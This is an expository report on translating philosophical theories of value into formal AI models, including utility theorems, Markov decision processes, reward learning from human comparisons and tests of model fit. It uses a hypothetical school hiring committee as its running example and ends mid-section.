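# Translating Philosophical Accounts of Value into Formal Models for AI

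## What philosophers of value and engineers each mean by value

Value theory is the part of philosophy that studies what is good, what makes one thing better than another and what people have reason to care about. Value alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. A philosopher usually states a view of value in ordinary language and defends it by argument. An engineer needs something a machine can compute, such as a ranking of outcomes, a score for each action or a rule for adjusting numbers as data come in. Turning a philosophical view into a computable form takes several steps, and at some of them a choice that looks purely mathematical settles a question philosophers disagree about.

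In a hypothetical example, a school's hiring committee is choosing a physics teacher from three candidates. Carla knows the most physics, Beth explains it best, and Amir is competent at both. The committee wants to treat all three fairly and is thinking of using an AI system to screen applications next time.

### What an account of value claims

An account of value is a philosophical view of what is good, how goods compare, or how someone's values may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* distinguishes several kinds of claim that use the word "good". A hiring committee may think it good, without qualification, that teenagers learn physics. It may think a job would be good for Beth, which is a claim about her welfare. Or it may think Carla is a good physicist, which is a claim about how she measures up as a physicist. One of these claims can be true when another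 is false. For example, the job could be good for Beth even if she were bad at it.

Philosophers also disagree about how many basic goods there are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the main division between monists, who hold that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything else, and pluralists, who hold that several things, such as knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. A monist committee would treat Carla's knowledge and Beth's clarity as two routes to the same end, and could in principle measure both in one unit. A pluralist committee may have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but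 they don't seem equally good either. Raz calls such options "incommensurable".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes changes of mind that come from new beliefs from changes in what a person values. If the committee drops Carla because her reference turns out to be a forgery, its values stay the same. If it watches Beth teach and comes to care more about patience than about mastery of the subject, its values have changed. Followers of David Hume hold that preferences are open to criticism only if they are inconsistent or rest on false beliefs. Their opponents see further grounds for criticism. Some argue that preferences are themselves a kind of belief and so can be mistaken. Others point to second-order preferences. For example, a committee member who favours applicants resembling himself may wish that he did not.

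### From an ordering to numbers

The mathematics starts with pairwise comparisons, in this case whether the committee regards one candidate as at least as good as another. If this holds in both directions, the two are equally good; if it holds in only one, one of them is better. An ordering is complete when, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive when, for example, Carla being at least as good as Beth, and Beth at least as good as Amir, implies that Carla is at least as good as Amir. The same notation can represent what the committee prefers or what is in fact better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two have the same logical structure, so a reader can't tell from the formulas alone which one a model describes.

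A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering of the options is complete and transitive. This is the simplest representation theorem, a proof that numbers of a certain kind can express an ordering exactly when the ordering obeys stated axioms.

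We can build the function by giving each candidate one point for every candidate they equal or beat, including themselves. If the committee ranks Carla above Beth and Beth above Amir, then Amir gets 1, Beth 2 and Carla 3. The count is reliable because the ranking is transitive, so Carla beats everyone Beth equals or beats. But the committee's preferences could form a cycle. It might prefer Carla to Beth for her physics, Beth to Amir for her explanations, and Amir to Carla for his handling of difficult classes. No numbers can represent these preferences, because Carla's would have to exceed Beth's, Beth's exceed Amir's, and Amir's exceed Carla's.

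A gap in the ordering also makes accurate scoring impossible. Of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, so if the committee finds Beth and Carla incommensurable, any pair of scores misrepresents its view. How often such gaps occur depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice, which makes the ordering complete automatically, because the school has to appoint someone. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better, and a committee can hire Carla without making that judgement. A machine given only the appointment cannot determine whether the committee thought Carla was better.

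Even where the numbers exist, they are far from unique. Each row of this table represents the committee's ordering correctly:

| Utility function | Amir | Beth | Carla | Average of Amir and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Large gap at the top | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Large gap at the bottom | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Suppose that a coin toss will decide between hiring Amir and hiring Carla. In the last column, the toss is exactly as good as hiring Beth by the simple count, better in the second row, and worse in the third. The ordering alone gives no reason to pick one row over another, so averages of such numbers are meaningless.

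Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to give the gaps a meaning. Suppose Carla has other offers, and if the committee approaches her and she declines, Beth will have gone elsewhere and only Amir will be left. Suppose also that the committee is indifferent between trying for Carla and taking Beth for certain when Carla has a three in four chance of accepting. If Amir is at 0, Carla is at 1, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes weighted by their chances, then Beth must be at ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The starting point and the unit are still arbitrary. With Amir at 1 and Carla at 5, Beth is at 4, and each value on this second scale is four times the value on the first, plus one. Any two scales that fit the same gambles are related in this way, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are.

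The gambles do not provide a way to compare different people's utilities. Two committee members could agree on every pair and every gamble even if one thinks Carla is superb and Amir is terrible, while the other thinks all three are middling. The same utility function represents both members' preferences. A system that adds or averages different people's utilities therefore needs a further assumption about how to compare them.

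### From numbers to a system that learns

Utility is assigned to outcomes, but a machine that acts usually faces a series of choices. Engineers model these choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. In the hiring case, a state records who is still available and whether the job is filled. The actions are the offers the committee can make, and Carla's chance of accepting is one of the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. So if it matters that the committee has already promised Beth the job, the designer must include the promise in the state. Otherwise, a reward that depends on the state can't take the promise into account.

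A reward function is a rule giving a learning system a number for each step it takes; the system learns to maximise the total. Learning of this kind, by trial and error, is reinforcement learning. The total usually discounts later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. The committee's utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, can serve as rewards: 0 for Amir, 7.5 for Beth and 10 for Carla. Suppose Carla needs one extra step to reply. With γ at 1, hiring Beth and trying for Carla are both worth 7.5. With γ at 0.9, trying for Carla is worth only 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so the system hires Beth because of the discount. Engineers discount partly for mathematical convenience, since it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Discounting is also philosophically contentious. John Rawls, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of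 Philosophy cites, denied that mere position in time is a rational ground for caring more or less about any part of one's life.

In reinforcement learning, rewards define the task, and the "value function" forecasts them. It gives the total discounted reward that a system can expect from a state if it follows a given policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. While the job is empty, nobody has earned any reward, but the state already has a value of 7.5 under the policy of hiring Beth and 6.75 under the policy of trying for Carla.

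Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for a helpful answer or a well-judged reference. Developers of language models therefore learn one from human comparisons, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual data, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, consist of a prompt and two responses, with a record of which response a person preferred. The school could do the same with applications by showing its members two files at a time. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this purpose, then connects choices to scores. If r is a candidate's score, the chance that a judge picks Carla over Beth is

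P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(Carla) − r(Beth)))).

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% chance that the judge picks the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the neural network that produces the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the judge picked the higher-scoring candidate and 1.31 if the judge picked the other. In the standard procedure, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises, developers then use the finished reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

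Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The gaps between scores also need care, because in this model a gap reflects how reliably people choose one thing over another, not how much better it is. The fitted gap becomes large if every committee member finds Carla very slightly stronger than Beth, but it is zero if half the committee thinks Carla superb and Beth hopeless and the other half thinks the reverse.

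*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the model assumes, among other things, that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that they don't depend on who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The labels are also flawed because people compare responses under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that people may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

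### Four uses of one word

"Value" has at least four uses in this field. One is moral value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, describes values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. In this sense, fairness to applicants has value whether or not the committee cares about it. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, and Gabriel accepts that in practice designers can only align a system with people's beliefs about value.

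Vogt (2025) notes in *AI and Value Alignment* that a person's "values" can mean particular values they accept, such as justice or efficiency, a whole outlook such as Confucianism, or their idea of a good life for themselves. Utility, by contrast, is a number that gives an option's place in an ordering but not the reason for that place. In reinforcement learning, the value function is a forecast of reward.

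Confusing the philosophical and engineering senses of value leads to mistakes. A hiring committee that always prefers men has consistent preferences. A utility function would represent them perfectly, and a reward model would learn them from the committee's choices, but neither would settle whether it is right to hire on that basis.

Smart and colleagues examined 94 alignment papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They started from four well-known alignment papers, most of them about training AI systems with human feedback, and followed the papers that cite them. Some reliance on preferences is therefore unsurprising, but this way of choosing papers does less to explain the missing definitions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the reliance on preferences the "preferentist" approach and objects that preferences leave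 out much of what people mean when they call something kind or unjust.

### Building first and choosing the values later

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles to encode. Hiring involves both. Vogt gives the example of disparate treatment, a legal doctrine that forbids employers to use a protected attribute such as race in their decisions. Turning that rule into an algorithm is a technical problem with a large literature. Solving it doesn't settle the normative questions of what to do if the law itself is unjust, or if fairness conflicts with accuracy.

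The normative part also includes choosing a target. A screening system could follow the committee's literal instructions, its intentions, the preferences its past choices reveal, the preferences it would have if it were rational and informed, its interests, or moral principles. These targets diverge when the committee makes mistakes or has bad aims. Its past appointments may reveal a prejudice, and a committee with a malicious aim might keep it even with better information. Misleading applicants about the workload could serve the school's interests and still be wrong. Gabriel favours principles, partly because they can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct a system within moral limits.

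*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that research focuses on the technical side of alignment and warned that neglecting the normative side risks missing important parts of it. Gabriel uses "simple thesis" for the idea that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them "load" whatever values they like afterwards. The idea has some merit, because a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ordering of a finite set of options, whatever the ordering is about, and a designer can put any numbers into a reward function.

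Gabriel replies that the choice of method may limit which values anyone can load. A reinforcement learner maximises reward over time under uncertainty, so it will probably be easier to align with moral theories that have the same structure, such as consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results. The best known of these is act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Other views fit this structure less well. The committee might hold that it need only find a teacher who is good enough, or that every applicant has a right to an unprejudiced reading, however many hours a prejudice would save. If the designer expresses that right as a penalty, a large enough saving outweighs it. If the designer makes it a fixed constraint, someone has to specify the constraint completely in advance, and Gabriel notes that learning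 systems tend to respect such constraints only approximately.

He adds that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent that can understand what a reason is, and most systems in 2020 could not. Language models have since weakened that point, but the argument about structure does not depend on it.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning implicitly builds in a crude utilitarianism of pleasure. On her account, the reward signal stands in for pleasure, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected reward. The parallel is good for the form of the reasoning but much weaker for its content, because utilitarians count everyone's happiness, whereas a reward function may count filled vacancies, honest references, or something of no worth to anybody. Roff accepts that the design of the reward determines whether an agent realises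 or undermines the values its makers had in mind. The formalism does require that the agent maximise, and that everything the reward counts go into one sum. Gabriel's more cautious version is therefore easier to defend, and he allows that the simple thesis may survive as an aim for engineers to work towards.

Gabriel thinks the normative question remains even if a machine learns its values from people, because someone must still decide whose conduct it learns from and whether to include people who behave badly. A model that learns from the school's past appointments learns what the committee did, but the committee may have been mistaken about what it ought to do.

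Later work on language models gives his reply some support. OpenAI asked the people who compared responses for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model, to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then reduced their judgements to a single reward signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) takes this as evidence that the technical and normative parts depend on each other. But this is only one design, and developers can instead train models to score each criterion separately. A system that has to pick one response still needs some rule for combining the scores.

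*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) observes that data on different targets differ in cost and reliability, which affects which technical approaches are feasible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) goes further and builds practical limits into the moral target itself. Its ideal is contractualism, which holds that the right decision is roughly the one the people affected would agree to. Working this out every time would take too much computation, so the paper proposes that AI systems aim at less demanding approximations when the ideal is impractical.

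## How to judge whether a formal model fits a philosophical view

Gabriel suspects that the choice of method can limit which values designers can build into a system. If so, designers need a way to tell when a model leaves out part of the philosophical view it is based on. This report proposes the four working tests below, which draw on philosophical work about concepts and models and on the social science of measurement. They are not an established standard.

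A model passes the structure test if it allows every pattern of comparison that the view allows and excludes those that the view excludes. It passes the meaning test if each symbol stands for something in the view, and the input test if someone can obtain the data the model needs. A whole system built on the model passes the behaviour test if it acts differently from one built on a rival view, in the way the original view implies it should.

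### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose the hiring committee cares about knowledge of physics and clarity of explanation. It holds that one candidate is better than another only if the first is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one, and that two candidates are equally good only if they match in both. It gives Carla 9 for physics and 6 for clarity, Beth 6 and 9, and Amir 5 and 5. On this view, Carla and Beth are each better than Amir but incommensurable with each other.

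One way to model this is to add up the weighted marks. With equal weights, Carla and Beth tie at 15, and with any other weights one of them scores higher, so the model fails the structure test. It also fails the meaning test, because the weights set a rate of exchange between physics and clarity, and the committee doesn't think there is one.

A second model keeps the two marks separate and compares them as the committee does. It passes both tests, but a written application contains little evidence of how clearly someone explains. To judge that, the committee would have to watch every applicant teach, which it can do for three people but not for two hundred.

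A developer might avoid this problem by showing the committee pairs of files and recording which candidate, if either, it thinks is better. A neural network could then learn to give each applicant two unlabelled numbers that reproduce the committee's answers under the same rule. This third model needs only comparisons, and it can represent the right patterns. But nobody knows what its numbers stand for, and one might track the prestige of the applicant's university.

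| Model | Structure | Meaning | Input (written applications only) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of marks | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails: one extra mark can decide between Carla and Beth |
| Two labelled marks | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Two fitted numbers | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes on the cases it has learned |

The last column is for a system that hires a candidate who is better than all the others and otherwise refers the choice back to the committee. A good model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the developer had told the system to settle open cases alphabetically, it would always hire Beth over Carla, even with the second model.

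### Carnap on replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a somewhat unclear concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, before doing any mathematics, the theorist uses examples and informal explanations to specify which use of the concept is at issue. Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

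Carnap then lists four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar to the old one in its intended uses. It should be exact, which usually means belonging to a clear and precise language. It should be fruitful, for example by helping to state general laws. It should also be simple, though this matters only once the other three are satisfied. The structure and meaning tests derive from similarity, and the behaviour test is more loosely related to fruitfulness. Exactness does little to separate good models of value from bad ones, since any reward function that runs on a computer is exact.

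Carnap's own work on confirmation shows what the method can achieve. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they can mean either that the evidence leaves the hypothesis with a probability above some threshold, or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Suppose Beth asks about local housing, and this raises the committee's estimate of the probability that she would accept the job from 20% to 40%. If the threshold is 50%, her question confirms the hypothesis that she would accept in the second sense but not in the first. Before Carnap separated the two senses, plausible assumptions about confirmation led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, because some of the assumptions were true of one sense and some of the other.

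Similarity does not require a perfect match, so a model of value may depart from the view it came from and still be a good explication. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday concept had included them, because the new classification was more useful. Carnap's method also allows several explications of one concept, suited to different purposes, with no single correct one.

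P. F. Strawson objected that to replace a concept is to "change the subject" rather than solve the philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when stated exactly. His reply works well for confirmation, where the confusion was real. It is less convincing for values, because people may have a claim to the original concept. If a school promises applicants a fair process and its developer replaces "fair" with something easier to compute, the applicants can reasonably complain that the subject has changed.

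### Adequacy for purpose

Scientists often know from the start that parts of a model are false, so Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that trying to confirm the model as a whole is usually a mistake. She proposes testing whether it is adequate for a particular purpose instead. In one sense, a model is adequate if using it on a single occasion achieves the purpose. In a more demanding sense, it is adequate only if a given type of user, applying it by a given method in given circumstances, is very likely to succeed. For example, a weighted sum of marks might be adequate in the first sense because it picks an excellent teacher this year, but too unreliable to be adequate in the second.

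An adequate model has to be more than accurate. It has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal all at once. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to a user who finds them too complex to follow. Parker also discusses a model that researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. It had to run fast enough for them to explore many policies within a five-year programme, so a slower and more detailed model could have served them worse. The input test also depends on circumstances. The committee can use separate marks for physics and clarity when it has three finalists, but not when it is sorting two hundred letters.

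Her account also helps with the behaviour test. A direct test examines how a model performs in a sample of its intended uses. When that is impossible or dangerous, evaluators have to rely on similar cases and allow for the differences. For example, the school could run its system on last year's applicants, but the results would be less informative if this year's applicants had very different backgrounds.

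One worry about this approach is that it leads people to blame a good model for the faults of its user or method. Parker answers that the model is judged inadequate only for that use, which leaves open whether to change the model or something else. A more important difficulty here is that a screening system could be adequate for filling vacancies quickly while ignoring everything the committee believes about good teaching. On Parker's account, faithful representation can be a purpose, but someone has to choose it. The structure and meaning tests make that choice explicit.

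Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a useful standard when one group generates data and another uses it. Alignment researchers are often in this position, since many train models on preference data that others collected for their own purposes.

### Construct validity

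Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct, and the procedure for inferring it from observable facts an operationalisation. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and that computer scientists tend to overlook the difference.

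One of their examples is a type of statistical model that many American school districts have used to measure teachers' effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure lacked reliability, meaning that it didn't give similar results when the construct stayed the same.

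A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, which correspond roughly to the four tests:

| Aspect of validity | Question | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | None in particular |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct, using the right ingredients in the right relation? | Structure and meaning |
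| Convergent | Do the results agree with other, trusted measures of the construct? | Meaning |
| Discriminant | Do the results vary in ways that suggest the measure is picking up something else? | Meaning |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the measure left out? | Behaviour |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Behaviour |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Behaviour |

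Fit, like validity, is a matter of degree. An example from American healthcare shows how much can depend on the meaning test. Some hospitals choose patients for extra care using models that measure need by the cost of a patient's care. But patients with poorer access to care have lower costs at the same level of need. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. The designers took cost to stand for need, but it stood for need combined with access.

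The input test raises a further problem when the data are people's judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some answers in preference data don't express any preference, because people asked to rate something will usually give a rating whether or not they have a view. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that what a reward model scores as harmful can depend heavily on whose answers the developer keeps, although removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, and the figure doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

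Consistent ratings also don't show that a score measures a single construct. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, so the data would look reliable, but a single helpfulness score would mix the two constructs.

### The audit of 94 alignment papers

To apply the structure and meaning tests, a reader has to know which view of value a model is supposed to represent. Smart and colleagues provide evidence on how often alignment researchers specify this. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited their four starting papers, sorted them by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94 for close reading.

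The team coded each paper with 13 questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Most questions offered two opposed answers and a third option for unclear cases. For example, annotators recorded whether a paper treated values as one or many, as measurable or not, as static or changing, and as preferences revealed by behaviour or as principles. The team added a question about whether a paper defined values at all after an initial reading showed how few did. Two team members read each paper and discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements.

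In one literature review, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable. Preferences represented values in 82% of the papers, and principles did in 9%. About 91% did not specify whose values they meant. About 87% used utility maximisation, which is expected given how the starting papers were chosen.

These figures are not equally reliable. The reported average agreement between annotators is about 85%, but the 15 rows of the paper's table average about 70%, perhaps because the higher figure includes disagreements that were later resolved. Annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, but only 54% on whether it treats them as one or many and 51% on whether it treats them as static. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is therefore not very reliable. Annotators agreed about three-quarters of the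 time on whether a paper defines values. Even if every disputed paper did define them, more than half of the papers would not.

Another result cannot be right as stated. Smart and colleagues write that 29 papers gave the number of human raters and that 77% of the papers using human raters did not. Together these figures imply that about 126 papers used human raters, but the sample had only 94 papers.

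The main finding holds despite these problems, and it matters for judging fit. A paper that doesn't define values skips Carnap's preliminary step of clarifying the concept, so nobody can show that its model has the wrong structure or that its symbols stand for the wrong things. Some papers in the sample also replace human raters with language models, which adds another layer of measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines that practice using Jacobs and Wallach's types of validity.

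### Can mathematics settle a vague question?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, object that mathematics alone cannot settle vague questions about what a system ought to do. The classic example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually no heap is left. Similarly, there may be no exact point at which a teacher becomes clear enough to hire.

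Dobbe and colleagues link three philosophical accounts of vagueness to three habits in AI research. Epistemicists think that a sharp boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is, which encourages researchers to look for it by collecting more data on people's preferences. Ontic incomparabilists think that no such boundary exists in the world, and the authors associate this view with critics who refuse certain systems altogether. Semantic indeterminists think that a community's use of language sets the boundary, so different communities can draw it in different places. The authors connect this view with the many competing definitions of fairness and the tools for making outcomes more equal. They treat each habit as a partial response to vagueness.

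Their most useful distinction for someone building a model is between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy. Suppose the committee has decided that clarity counts twice as much as physics but hasn't told the developer. The developer is uncertain about the weight, can represent it with a range of probabilities, and can narrow the range by observing more decisions. If the committee has never decided how the two compare, there is no weight to discover. The same method would still produce one, and more data would make the system more confident in a weight that nobody had adopted.

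Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected by a system should deliberate, with real opportunities to dissent, when developers define the problem, choose the features, optimise the system and deploy it. They extend Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, which she developed for an individual's decision, to political decisions among groups.

A formal model can at least show where someone has to make a decision, even though a formula cannot supply a standard that nobody has agreed on. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire the "most qualified applicant". People can agree on that phrase while disagreeing about what it means. To write a program, somebody has to choose a definition of good job performance and a way to predict it, and others can then dispute those choices.

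Mathematics can also show that two demands conflict. Critics of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, pointed out that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. Suppose a tool catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk in each group do reoffend. In the first group it labels 50 people high-risk, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it labels 20 people high-risk, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make a high-risk label mean the same chance of reoffending in each group while also wrongly labelling the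 same share of non-reoffenders and missing the same share of reoffenders. The arithmetic proves that someone must choose between the two standards, but not which one they should choose.

Dobbe and colleagues could accept this, since it leaves the choice to people. Making a choice explicit also has drawbacks. Abebe and colleagues note that vague standards let decision-makers respond to unusual cases, and let legislators pass laws whose details they could never agree on. Other people may also not see a choice that is explicit to a programmer. Jacobs and Wallach warn that when experts conduct disputes about values as disputes about mathematics, those disputes become less accessible to the people affected.

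How much a model reveals therefore depends on its form and on who gets to see it. With two labelled marks, Carla and Beth go back to the committee, which can see that it still has to decide how physics compares with clarity. With a weighted sum, the developer has already decided this by choosing the weights, and the committee may never find out.

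## Preference satisfaction as a reward function

The most common way to translate value into mathematics starts from the view that what is good for people is getting what they prefer. So if the hiring committee prefers Carla to Beth, hiring Carla is better for the committee, whatever its reasons. The view suits engineers because it requires only facts about what people prefer, not a theory of good teaching. A developer turns those preferences into a utility function, then turns the utility function into a reward for each step. Each conversion works only if the preferences have a particular structure.

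### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern identified which preferences a utility function can represent when outcomes are uncertain. Their axioms apply to gambles, such as pA + (1−p)C, which gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
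| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | For 0 < p < 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C |
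| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Suppose the committee prefers Carla to Beth, but there is an even chance that the school will cancel the post. Independence requires the committee still to prefer an even chance of Carla to an even chance of Beth, since the outcome if the post is cancelled is the same either way. Continuity allowed the committee to place Beth at ¾ on a scale from Amir to Carla, because it requires that some chance of getting Carla, with Amir otherwise, be exactly as good as getting Beth for certain.

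The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u with two properties. A ≿ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their chances:

u(pA + (1−p)C) = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(C).

As before, only the starting point and the unit are arbitrary. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone calculates utilities. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such numbers to the grammar of a language and the preference ordering to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. On the meaning test, then, the numbers stand for what the committee prefers, and they stand for what is good only if preference satisfaction is the right account of the good.

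### From outcomes to steps

This kind of utility function can score a whole history, such as everything that happens in a hiring round, but a reinforcement learner needs a number at each step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences make this true.

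An easy method is to reward each step with the change in utility it brings. The changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four axioms are enough. But the reward for a step may then depend on every earlier step. Offering Carla the job might earn 10 in one history and −5 in another where the committee had already promised it to Beth. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

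A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a first step, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step added at the front. The axiom requires that adding t to any two gambles multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences shouldn't mention utilities, so they rearrange it. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the utility of a gamble, which gives

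[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A.

Suppose γ(t) is 1 and t is a week's wait. Both gambles are then coin tosses. In one, the committee hires Carla after a week if the coin lands heads and Beth at once if it lands tails. In the other, it hires Beth after a week on heads and Carla at once on tails. In both gambles, each teacher has an even chance of being hired and there is an even chance of a wait. The axiom requires the committee not to care which teacher's arrival is delayed.

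Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles on finite histories satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is the rest of the history. The discount can vary from step to step, and the preferences determine it. In the earlier example, a discount of 0.9 made the system hire Beth instead of trying for Carla. On this account, 0.9 is the right discount only if the committee does care that much less about what happens after a wait.

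Under the fifth axiom, a first step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations but can't reverse it. This rules out the effect of a promise. The committee would prefer to hire Carla over Beth if it had promised nothing, but prefers Beth once it has promised her the job. Multiplying a positive difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it negative. Returning a favour has the same structure, since what someone did earlier changes which later act is better.

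*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as settled by this theorem. Researchers now know which preferences a Markov reward can represent, but that doesn't show that people's values have that form. The value people place on keeping promises, for example, seems not to.

### A demand that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found such limits by starting from behaviour. In their set-up, Alice must choose rewards that will lead a learner, Bob, to perform a task she has in mind. She can specify the task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking some policies above others, or ranking some trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length) above others. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps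 or, failing that, a nearer goal within twenty. A reward function expresses a task about policies if the expected discounted total reward from the starting state puts the policies in the order Alice wants. It expresses a task about trajectories if each trajectory's own discounted total does the same. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes cases no Markov reward can express.

Their main example has two states and requires a different action in each. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into a requirement to take the same action in both, which is easier to read as a moral principle.

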